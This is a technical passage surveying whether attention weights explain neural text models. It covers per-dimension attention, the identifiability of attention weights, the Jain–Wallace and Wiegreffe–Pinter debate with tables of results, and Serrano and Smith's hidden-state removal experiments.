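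The clearest evidence comes from a version without the first stage, in which pooling works directly on word vectors. Shen and colleagues tested it on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing one weight per word with one per dimension raised accuracy from 79.81% to 83.12%, or about 325 more correct answers on 9,824 test pairs. The model grew from 0.45 to 0.54 million parameters, not counting the word vectors, and the difference matches the 300 × 300 matrix that replaced the scoring vector. On a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, accuracy rose from 47.47% to 48.87%, or about 31 of 2,210 sentences, which is much weaker evidence.

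The gain of 3.31 points more likely comes from the freedom in the two-word example. The pooled vector can take one coordinate mainly from the verb and another mainly from a noun, which a single weight per word doesn't allow. Shen and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to ambiguous words, arguing that a single score can't separate a word's meanings, whereas a score for each dimension can select the dimensions that fit the context. But in the version without the first stage, which gives their best comparison, a word's scores depend only on its own vector, so "glass" gets the same scores in every sentence. The rest of the sentence affects its weights only through the softmax, which normalizes its score in each dimension against the other words' scores.

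The evidence about ambiguity is a pair of pictures. One compares the scores for "glass" in "The glass bottle is big" and "A man is pouring a glass of tea". The other compares the scores for "close" in a sentence about a restaurant and one about a cyclist. In both, the two lists of scores look very different. These pictures come from the full network, in which the hidden state at "glass" already contains information from neighbouring words. Different hidden states would give different scores under almost any scoring function, including one with a single output. The pictures therefore show that context affects the scores, but not that particular dimensions stand for particular meanings.

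### One weight per head lies in between

Multi-head attention falls between one weight per token and one per dimension. Each head computes a single weight per token and applies it to its own block of value dimensions. The original transformer has eight heads of 64 dimensions, so each token has 8 weights at each step, compared with 1 in single-head attention and 512 in per-dimension attention. Two heads with one value dimension each could produce the (1.8, 1.8) of the two-word example. Multiple heads therefore remove most of the restriction in that example, though it still holds inside each block.

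Besides using a different number of weights than a transformer head, Choi and colleagues apply them directly to the coordinates of the hidden state. A transformer head applies its weights to values, which a learned matrix computes from the hidden state, so training can determine which directions of the state go into a block.

*An Attention Free Transformer* (Zhai, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) describes its design as attention with as many heads as dimensions. In each dimension, a token's weight depends on that coordinate of its key and on a learned number for the pair of positions. The query doesn't affect the weights and only scales the result afterwards. The design modelled small images better than standard transformers of the same depth and width, but modelled text slightly worse. It never computes the attention maps explicitly, so anyone who wanted to look at them would have to reconstruct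 them.

Adding heads gives each token more attention weights, but it improves a transformer only up to a point. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SAS*, trained a small language model with 768-dimensional states and different numbers of heads. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then rose again as the number of heads increased to 96. Bolya, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Hydra Attention*, found the same turning point in an image classifier of the same width, whose accuracy dropped sharply beyond 12 heads.

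This is probably because queries and keys shrink along with the values. With 96 heads in a 768-dimensional model, each head scores tokens by comparing two vectors of only 8 numbers. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020), performance improved steadily as the number of heads grew when the size of each head stayed fixed. In *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), Shazeer, Lan and colleagues kept the small heads but let every head's scores draw on the queries and keys of all the others. This allowed them to use 768 heads with one dimension each. On a question-answering test, this version of BERT scored 90.5, compared with 89.2 for 12 heads with the same mixing and 88.5 for ordinary 12-head attention. Shazeer and colleagues add that using 768 heads is probably impractical because it requires so much computation.

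The scoring networks of Choi and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues compute each dimension's score from the entire hidden state, so they don't have the problem of short keys. This helps explain why one score per dimension worked in both cases.

It is less clear how much the last step, from heads to dimensions, adds. Shen and colleagues' network without its directional masks reached 84.66% on SNLI, compared with 84.17% for eight heads of 75 dimensions, a gap of about 48 test pairs. Both used per-dimension pooling on top. The two networks also differ in how they compute scores and in whether they receive information about word order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of weights. On the film reviews the gap was 0.27 points, or six sentences. Im and Cho (2017), in *Distance-based Self-Attention Network for Natural Language Inference*, found that multi-head attention between tokens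 performed better than per-dimension attention in their own implementation, and they kept per-dimension attention only for the pooling step.

Im and Cho's other reason was memory. Attention between all pairs of n tokens needs n² weights per head, so giving each of 600 dimensions its own weights takes 75 times as many weights as using eight heads. In *Bi-Directional Block Self-Attention for Fast and Memory-Efficient Sequence Modeling*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured the memory and time their earlier network used on SNLI. It took 2,267 MB of graphics memory and 587 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 1,245 MB and 345 seconds for multi-head attention. On longer passages from a reading-comprehension set, it needed more than the 11 GB on their graphics card. Pooling and translation avoid most of this extra memory and time because they need only one list of weights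 per token at each step.

### Looking for meaning in single dimensions

Choi and colleagues also examined what the separate weights had learned. The weights for one sentence pair form a block of numbers indexed by source word, translated word and each of 2,000 dimensions, which the researchers reduced to flat pictures in three ways.

Averaging the scores over the dimensions gives an ordinary alignment grid. For an English sentence and its German translation, this grid closely resembled those from the two systems with one weight per word. Choi and colleagues found it more sharply focused, but they did not measure alignment error on a larger sample. The resemblance suggests that word alignments are broadly similar across dimensions, but as the two-word example shows, such a grid reveals little about the context vector. Bolya and colleagues refused to average the maps of their own one-dimension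 heads and called the outcome a "meaningless result", because each dimension encodes different information. That seems too strong for Choi and colleagues' grid, which recovers a believable alignment, but it is a fair warning about reading the grid as an explanation. Shen and colleagues also averaged over dimensions to produce the heat maps from which they concluded that nouns and verbs receive much attention and words like "is" receive little.

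Averaging the weights over the translated words shows how much each source word contributes to each dimension. Choi and colleagues printed the first 50 dimensions. Most cells were close to zero, and each source word had its own pattern of high weights, so the dimensions don't all have the same alignment.

Finally, they drew a full grid for each of several single dimensions and published six of the grids. One had its weight on the articles "a" and "the", and another on the prepositions "to" and "of". A third focused on the nouns "strategy", "election" and "Obama", and a fourth on what they called adjectives, "Republican" and the fragment "re-". A fifth resembled the ordinary alignment. The last had high weights on "Republican", "strategy", "election" and "Obama", which they interpreted as the topic of politics. They concluded that some dimensions represent syntax and others meaning.

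Six dimensions are 0.3% of the total, and Choi and colleagues don't say how they chose them or how many others they looked at. All six grids come from one sentence, in which nearly every noun is about politics, so the "noun" and "politics" dimensions are hard to tell apart. They differ by a single word, "Republican". The fragment "re-" also isn't an adjective.

A rough calculation shows how easily such groups could arise by chance. The six grids name nine different tokens, so suppose the sentence had ten, and that each dimension gave each token a high weight at random with probability one half. A particular group, such as only the two articles, would then appear in one dimension out of 1,024, or about two of the 2,000. Real weights aren't random in this way, and hidden states at similar words probably resemble one another. But anyone searching 2,000 dimensions of one short sentence can expect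 to find several neat-looking groups, whether or not the dimensions mean anything.

Choi and colleagues write that they saw the same patterns in other examples, without saying whether the dimensions were the same or how many sentences they checked. If the same dimension picked out articles in many sentences, chance would be a poor explanation. A better test would choose the "article" dimension using one set of sentences, then measure on a new set how much of its weight falls on articles compared with other dimensions.

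Even a dimension that passed this test might not represent articles. The weights show where the decoder reads a coordinate from, but not what the coordinate encodes there. As in the "l'homme" example, the state at "the" can already contain information about the noun, which a German decoder needs to choose among "der", "die" and "das". The dimension might also be idle. Its weights must sum to one, so if the coordinate is near zero at articles, the decoder can put the weight there and read almost nothing. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found whole attention heads that use the full stop this way. The grids show the weights without the coordinates they multiply, so we can't tell from them whether a dimension reads articles or is idle.

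Choi and colleagues also did not intervene on the model. They could have replaced the weights of the "article" dimension with the average weights over all dimensions and checked whether the German articles got worse while the rest of the translation stayed the same. Without such a test, the names of the six dimensions are plausible but unconfirmed. Training does not require an individual dimension to represent one recognisable thing, so later researchers look for learned features instead.

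### How many sets of weights give the same context vector

Per-dimension weights are finer than ordinary attention weights, but in one respect they describe the model less exactly, because they are much less identifiable. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The difference follows from applying their result about long inputs to the designs above. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues discuss this, but the derivation is short.

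With one weight per token, only one set of weights can produce a given context vector if the hidden states are affinely independent, meaning that no state equals a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. Three points in a plane, for example, are affinely independent unless they lie on a line. To see why the weights are unique, suppose two sets give the same context vector, and let δ_t be the difference between them at position t. Both sets sum to 1, so the differences sum to 0. Both give the same vector, so δ_1 h_1 + … + δ_n h_n = 0. If the states are affinely independent, every δ_t must then be zero. With 2,000 dimensions and sentences of at most 50 words, as in Choi and colleagues' training data, the hidden states are normally affinely independent.

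In per-dimension attention, the n weights in each dimension have to satisfy only two equations. They must sum to 1, and the weighted sum of the n coordinates must equal c[d]. Unless the coordinate is the same at every token, the weights can change in n − 2 independent directions while c[d] stays fixed. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is 18 directions in each dimension, or 36,000 across all 2,000 dimensions. The context vector determines only 2,000 of the 38,000 quantities left to choose once the weights in each dimension must sum to 1.

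Brunner and colleagues' general formula says that if D value dimensions share one set of weights over n tokens, there are at least n − D − 1 free directions whenever that number is positive. One dimension gives n − 2, and a transformer head with 64 dimensions gives n − 65, as in the earlier example of 70 tokens. The output therefore constrains the weights more when more dimensions share them. With 2,000 dimensions, the weights can be unique for inputs of up to 2,001 tokens.

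The smallest case with any freedom has three tokens. Let their values in some dimension be 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A grid for this dimension would show the middle token as dominant in one case and as the least important in the other, yet the decoder would receive the same number. (With two tokens, n − 2 is zero, so the weights in the earlier example are in fact unique.)

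Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this kind of counting leaves out the scoring step, which may not be able to produce the alternative weights. In a transformer head, the table of scores is a product of queries and keys, so its rank can't exceed the length of a key, which rules out many of the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues' result suggests, though still not unique. Rank doesn't limit the scores in Choi and colleagues' design, because the scoring network's hidden layer is as wide as the list of scores. But their network has to produce the weights for every sentence with one set of parameters, so it surely can't reach all 36,000 directions independently.

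As a remedy for non-unique weights, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose giving each head a value vector as long as the token's own vector and adding the heads' outputs, whereas the original design joins shorter outputs end to end. Each weight then applies to many more dimensions, and accuracy on ten text-classification datasets fell little or not at all. Choi and colleagues do the opposite by applying each weight to only one dimension, which makes their design more flexible but also makes its weights non-unique.

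Another response is to keep the model and remove the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder effective attention. For a single dimension, it is proportional to the values themselves, so in the three-token example both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The token with the largest value gets the largest effective weight whatever scores the network computed. The result is unique because the values and the output determine it, so it adds no information to them.

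These numbers also sum to 0.6, so they are no longer shares of a whole. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, adjust the subtraction so that the weights still sum to 1, and call the result efficient attention. Both sets in the example then become one third each. Naim and Asher state that efficient weights can never be negative, but the same three values give a counterexample. The softmax weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which sum to 1 and give the same output of 0.15.

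Naim and Asher explain that uniqueness matters because a faithful explanation should support the claim "if the weights had been different, the output would have been different". When many sets of weights give the same output, that claim fails for most of the alternatives. By this standard, the detailed pattern in a single dimension explains little about a particular translation.

Each weight still determines how much the context vector changes when the same coordinate of that token's state changes. The sets (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give the same output when the values are 0, 1 and 2. If the middle value rises to 1.5 and the weights stay fixed, the output becomes 1.4 with the first set and 1.1 with the second. An experiment that changed the hidden states could therefore distinguish the two sets.

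## Swapping the attention weights of text classifiers

Researchers can check a translation model's attention map against a word alignment. For a film review, they can check the map against the words people mark as making the review positive or negative, but a match shows only that the map is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, they have to test it against the model itself, for example by changing the weights by hand and seeing whether the prediction changes. From this and other tests, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain a classifier's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted some of this evidence but rejected much of what Jain and Wallace inferred from it.

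### The classifiers and the two requirements

Jain and Wallace's main model processes a text with a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent encoder much like the one Bahdanau and colleagues used. A single additive attention step averages the hidden states into one context vector, and an output layer turns that vector into a prediction. Each text therefore has one heat map, and there is no need to choose among heads or layers.

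For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained a model with a much simpler encoder, which passes each word's vector through a layer separately. The hidden state at "movie" then contains information only about "movie". Attention averages these states as before, so they call this the average encoder.

Jain and Wallace tested two-class classification on seven datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains film reviews averaging 179 tokens. Three others contain tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, posts about baseball or hockey from 20 Newsgroups, and business or world news from AG News. The last two contain hospital discharge summaries averaging around 2,000 tokens. The model detects diabetes in one set and distinguishes chronic from acute anaemia in the other. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Shen and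 colleagues had used.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that attention weights should have two properties if they are faithful explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions. If very different weights give the same prediction, they argued, those weights are as plausible an explanation of it as the original weights.

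One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high attention weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the probability at 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

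### Do the weights agree with gradients?

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient × input, which estimates how much a word affects the output with the attention weights held fixed.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on the share of word pairs in a text that both methods rank in the same order. τ is 1 if all pairs match, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs match. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes in a dataset.

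| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, average encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
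| Anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM did worse because its hidden states mix information from many words. A short derivation supports this. Let θ be the weight vector of the output layer, so that the prediction depends on θ · c, where c is the context vector. In the average encoder, word t affects only its own state, h_t. With the attention weights fixed, its gradient score is therefore its effect on θ · h_t multiplied by its attention weight α_t, so α_t is a factor of the score it is compared with. In the BiLSTM, word t can affect every state, so its score combines its effects on all of them, each multiplied by that state's attention weight, and α_t is only one of those weights.

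Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and focused their criticism on other parts. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, questioned the measure because Kendall's τ counts the order of unimportant words as much as the order of important ones. If 170 of the 179 tokens in a review hardly matter, about 90% of all pairs consist of two such tokens, and their order is mostly noise. Using Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest values, Mohankumar and colleagues found an agreement with gradients of 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.80 on IMDb. Their models read in one direction only, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. Pearson correlation can also depend too much on the largest values, since a single shared peak can make it high.

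Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection about noise. They replied that noise should have lowered the correlations for the average encoder too, and it hadn't. This reply is weaker for gradients, because the average encoder's gradient scores contain the attention weights as a factor, even for unimportant words. Their better reply was that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than leave-one-out agreed with attention on every dataset except SNLI, although noise should affect that comparison too.

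It is also unclear how much agreement to expect. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement shouldn't be a criterion. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth and that any threshold for a good correlation is subjective. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them wouldn't use the gradients instead. The correlations show that a BiLSTM's attention and gradients rank words differently, but not which ranking is right.

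### Shuffled weights, and weights found by search

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights among the tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This test doesn't need another explanation method. For the "waste" review, the median change in probability was 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some where one token had held most of the weight.

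They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. For each text, an optimiser adjusted the weights directly, and in classification the probability could change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the divergence came close to 0.69.

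A three-token example shows why this is easy when the output is a single number. Suppose the text is "what a waste", and that the output layer gives the three hidden states scores θ · h_t of −3, −5 and −4 (invented numbers). All three are negative because the BiLSTM has already spread information about "waste" to its neighbours. With weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the weighted sum is

0.05 × (−3) + 0.05 × (−5) + 0.90 × (−4) = −4,

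which the output layer converts to a probability of 0.018 that the text is positive. The weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 also give −4 and therefore exactly the same probability. The heat map has changed completely, with a divergence of 0.37, but the prediction hasn't changed at all.

As with a single coordinate in per-dimension attention, n weights can move in n − 2 independent directions without changing the result. That gives one direction for the three weights here and 177 for the 179 weights of an average IMDb review. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to this flexibility in their reply, saying it is no surprise that a search succeeds when it can combine 179 numbers into one and starts afresh for every text. They add that shuffling had a larger effect in question answering on CNN news articles, where the model has many possible answers.

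The example also shows why shuffling the weights often changes the prediction little. Moving the weight of 0.90 from "waste" to "what" gives a probability of 0.041, and moving it to "a" gives 0.008. Since all three states point towards a negative review, any weighted average of them does too.

The exception in Jain and Wallace's results was patients whom the model classified as having diabetes. For them, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found few very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes and that the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. Suppose the text is "takes insulin daily" and the scores are −3, 5 and −3. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give a sum of 4.2 and a probability of 0.985. Keeping the probability within 0.01 of that requires a weight of at least 0.83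 on "insulin", because the other two states have negative scores. A summary with no sign of diabetes has no such word, so its weights can change much more without affecting the prediction much.

For the same positive patients, the rank correlation τ between the weights and gradients was 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the negative ones. The two tests therefore give conflicting results about which cases have the more trustworthy heat maps. The conflict seems to reflect a weakness of the rank correlation more than of the weights, because a few decisive words make up a tiny share of the token pairs it compares in a summary of about 2,000 tokens.

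Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states are in ordinary models by taking the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in a text, which is 1 when all states point in the same direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. They then retrained the models with an added penalty for similar states. On IMDb this lowered the average cosine from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. After retraining, shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs considerably. The result supports Jain and Wallace's warning about ordinary BiLSTM classifiers, whose heat maps can highlight a few words sharply even when the hidden states are nearly interchangeable, but it also shows that the insensitivity they found is not a property of attention in general.

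### Does the classifier need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether these datasets were a fair test. If a classifier does just as well without learned attention, shuffling its weights should have little effect, and that result is not evidence about models that need attention. They retrained the BiLSTM with every token's weight fixed at 1/n and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

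On AG News, the model with uniform weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. The difference was also small on 20 Newsgroups (0.934 against 0.942) and SST (0.822 against 0.831). It was larger on IMDb (0.879 against 0.902), anaemia (0.899 against 0.938) and diabetes (0.706 against 0.775). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news sets from their later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of these, 20 Newsgroups, had by far the lowest correlations with gradients among the classification sets.

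This is a good reason not to generalise from AG News to other tasks. The heat maps for AG News still can't be taken as explanations, though, because a reader can't tell from a map that the model could have done without attention. Such a model may also still have come to rely on it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared two ways of imposing uniform weights. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when the weights were uniform in both training and testing, but by 6.3 points when a model trained with ordinary attention was given uniform weights only at test time. Shuffling the learned weights reduced accuracy by 5.1 points. So the trained model does use its attention somewhat, even though another model can learn to do almost as well without it.

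Vashishth and colleagues argued that Jain and Wallace's conclusions apply mainly to tasks with a single input text. In those tasks, each token's attention score depends only on its own hidden state, which they regard as a form of gating. With two texts, the second helps determine the scores for the first. On SNLI, uniform weights reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, even when the model was also trained with them. Uniform weights also sharply reduced translation quality.

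The drop on SNLI is large because making the weights uniform removes the second sentence from the calculation. According to the formulas that Vashishth and colleagues give for this model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Without it, the model can only guess among three answers. This shows that the model needs the weights, but not that a heat map ranks the first sentence's words correctly. On SNLI, Jain and Wallace found correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 between attention weights and gradients, about the same as for film reviews, where attention is much less necessary.

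### Weights that a whole model has learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to the search is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A scoring network computes them from the hidden states, and this network is trained together with everything else. Jain and Wallace bypassed the network and inserted their own weights. They had acknowledged that the network might be unlikely to produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter go further and argue that we can't treat the alternative weights as an equally good explanation unless a model actually produces them.

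*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of later work, credits Jain and Wallace with establishing that multiple attention patterns can implement the same computation. Their search shows only that the output layer would give the same answer if it received other weights, not that the whole classifier could compute those weights.

Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, make the more radical objection that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model. That seems too strong for these classifiers. Attention is their second-to-last step, so Jain and Wallace could change the weights while leaving every hidden state unchanged. The resulting combination of states and weights is artificial, though, because the trained model might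 never produce it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary without any interference, by training the same classifier eight times from different random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied widely from run to run. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed. This weakens the search's evidence against attention, but it is also a problem for anyone reading the heat maps, because the words highlighted for those patients depend partly on the random start.

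They then trained an adversary, a complete second classifier that had to match the first one's predictions while attending to different tokens. For each text, training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending elsewhere. Unlike the search, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a fragment of an IMDb review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary token. The trained adversary couldn't move as far from the original weights and kept more than 0.1 of the weight on each of several tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from comparisons like this that the search had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is.

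Their full results for IMDb are less reassuring than this example suggests. With λ at 0.001, the adversary's weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the originals, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original model's by 0.022 on average, but half of that gap remained with λ at zero, when the second model only had to copy the first. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On SST, too, the divergence could grow almost without limit with little change in the predictions. On Diabetes, however, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original's F1 score of 0.775, but at 0.646 the score fell to 0.690, below that of the model with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that most of their curves lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

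Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an adversary of this kind counts against an explanation method only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful. The adversary computes its own weights, but it also has its own BiLSTM, which may gather the evidence at different positions. The original heat maps and the adversary's could therefore each describe what their own model does. Jain and Wallace's search doesn't change the hidden states, so it does test the original model, but with weights that this model didn't compute.

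### Testing the weights on a simpler network

Last, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights point to useful words. They trained a network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. If a set of weights picks out informative words, it should help this network too. The table gives the F1 scores with four sources of weights, including an adversary trained with λ at 0.001.

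| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures something about which words matter, rather than being arbitrary. On IMDb, the adversary's weights reduced the network's score to 0.700, barely above the 0.67 or so that a program would get by calling every review positive.

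Wiegreffe and Pinter write that adversarial weights are usually incapable of guiding the simpler network. This holds for the two film-review sets, but on diabetes the adversary's weights did better than uniform ones, and on anaemia they did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result partly to such records having only a few telling words, which makes helpful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the originals on anaemia.

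The test shows that the BiLSTM's weights tend to fall on informative words, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, as a faithful explanation requires. The weights might also carry more than word importance. The BiLSTM computes them after processing the whole text, so if it has already identified a mixed review as positive, it might put its weight on the praise and so pass that label on to the simpler network.

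The IMDb adversary scored 0.905 as a complete model, but the words it attended to were nearly useless to a network that saw them one at a time. The evidence for its predictions must have been in the hidden states at those positions, which its BiLSTM had filled with information from elsewhere in the review. A heat map of its attention weights would correctly show which states the adversary used but give a badly wrong idea of which words it used.

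### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace's argument also depends on the premise that a good explanation rules out very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this premise. They argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

One of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples shows both the appeal and the limits of this reply. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in such examples, the alternative weights select another occurrence of the correct word. Either "garden" gives the right answer, so we should expect the output to stay the same. But only the second "garden" tells us where Sandra is. A model that relied on the first would be right by luck and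 would give the wrong answer if John went somewhere else, so someone checking the model needs to know which one it used.

Jain and Wallace had conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. Four years later, Jain gave a joint talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that several valid causes can exist and asked whether we can tell from attention which one the model used. He also agreed that researchers should study the attention model as a whole, not one heat map, but wondered why, in that case, they show heat maps for a handful of examples.

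Part of the disagreement arises because people read two different claims into a heat map. One is that the prediction depended on the weight being where it was, so that moving it would have changed the output. Jain and Wallace's experiments refute this for many texts, whether or not the model could have produced the other weights itself. The other claim is that the model combined its hidden states in these proportions, which is true by construction even if other proportions would have worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the alternative weights don't describe what the model did. But people who look at a heat map usually want to know what the prediction depended on, and Jain and Wallace's result matters more for that purpose.

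The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions under which an explanation is a plausible reconstruction of a decision, even if it isn't faithful, much as people give sensible reasons for their actions without knowing what happened in their brains. Under those definitions, several explanations can coexist, and the way to evaluate them is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, describe the reverse case, a weather model that predicts rain from the premise that the god of thunder is angry. Reporting this premise would be a faithful explanation but not a plausible one, and the model's designer would need to know about it.

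Jain and Wallace had said, however, that they were asking about faithfulness, and on that question Wiegreffe and Pinter accept much of their case. They call the requirement of uniqueness well defined and see value in testing alternative weights. They also write that their own adversaries should make anyone cautious about looking to attention for the one true account of a prediction. According to Bibal and colleagues, researchers have shown that developers can also deliberately train a model to display misleading attention weights.

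*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends its attention scores with the argument about uniqueness and describes Jain and Wallace's work as rebutted. That argument removes one objection, but it provides no evidence that any particular model's weights are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter offered their tests so that researchers could check this for their own models.

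### What the two sides agree on

In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe said they had agreed on many things. Both papers looked for faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both found, with varying success, very different weights that gave similar outputs. They also agreed that whether attention is a faithful explanation depends on the dataset and the model. By then, both thought that attention in LSTM classifiers can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that there is no general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) likewise found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

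They also thought the question had changed. Their 2019 classifiers had one attention step, one head and one query. They counted about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a 100-token input in LLaMA 13B, a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads. They concluded that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs, and that research had moved towards the general mechanisms inside transformers, where understanding attention still mattered. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute was largely about encoder classifiers and relied mainly on how sensitive their predictions were to changes in attention.

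## Removing hidden states in order of attention

Shuffling a classifier's attention weights changes all of them at once, so it can't show which hidden states the prediction depended on. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed hidden states instead, first one at a time and then in ranked order. Working independently of Jain and Wallace, they used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention step, not whether a weight reveals anything about the word at its position, since an encoder may already have spread that word's information across the text.

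### Removing the most attended state

To remove a state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to 1. Without this division, the context vector would shrink to lengths that did not occur in training. They then ran the output layer on the new context vector and checked whether the most probable class had changed, which they call a decision flip.

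A line of algebra gives the effect of removing state t:

new c − old c = α_t / (1 − α_t) × (c − h_t)

Removing a hidden state causes a larger change when its attention weight is higher and when it lies farther from the context vector, which is the weighted average of the states. Removing a state with a weight of 0.5 has no effect if the state equals the context vector.

The main model was a hierarchical attention network. Its first attention step combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and its second combines the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole text. Serrano and Smith removed states only at the second step, so each state represented a sentence. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. For each text, they compared removing the most attended sentence with removing a different sentence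 chosen at random. The last three columns give percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Classes | Sentences per text | Top sentence flips the decision | Only the top sentence does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 10 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 10 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 84.2 |
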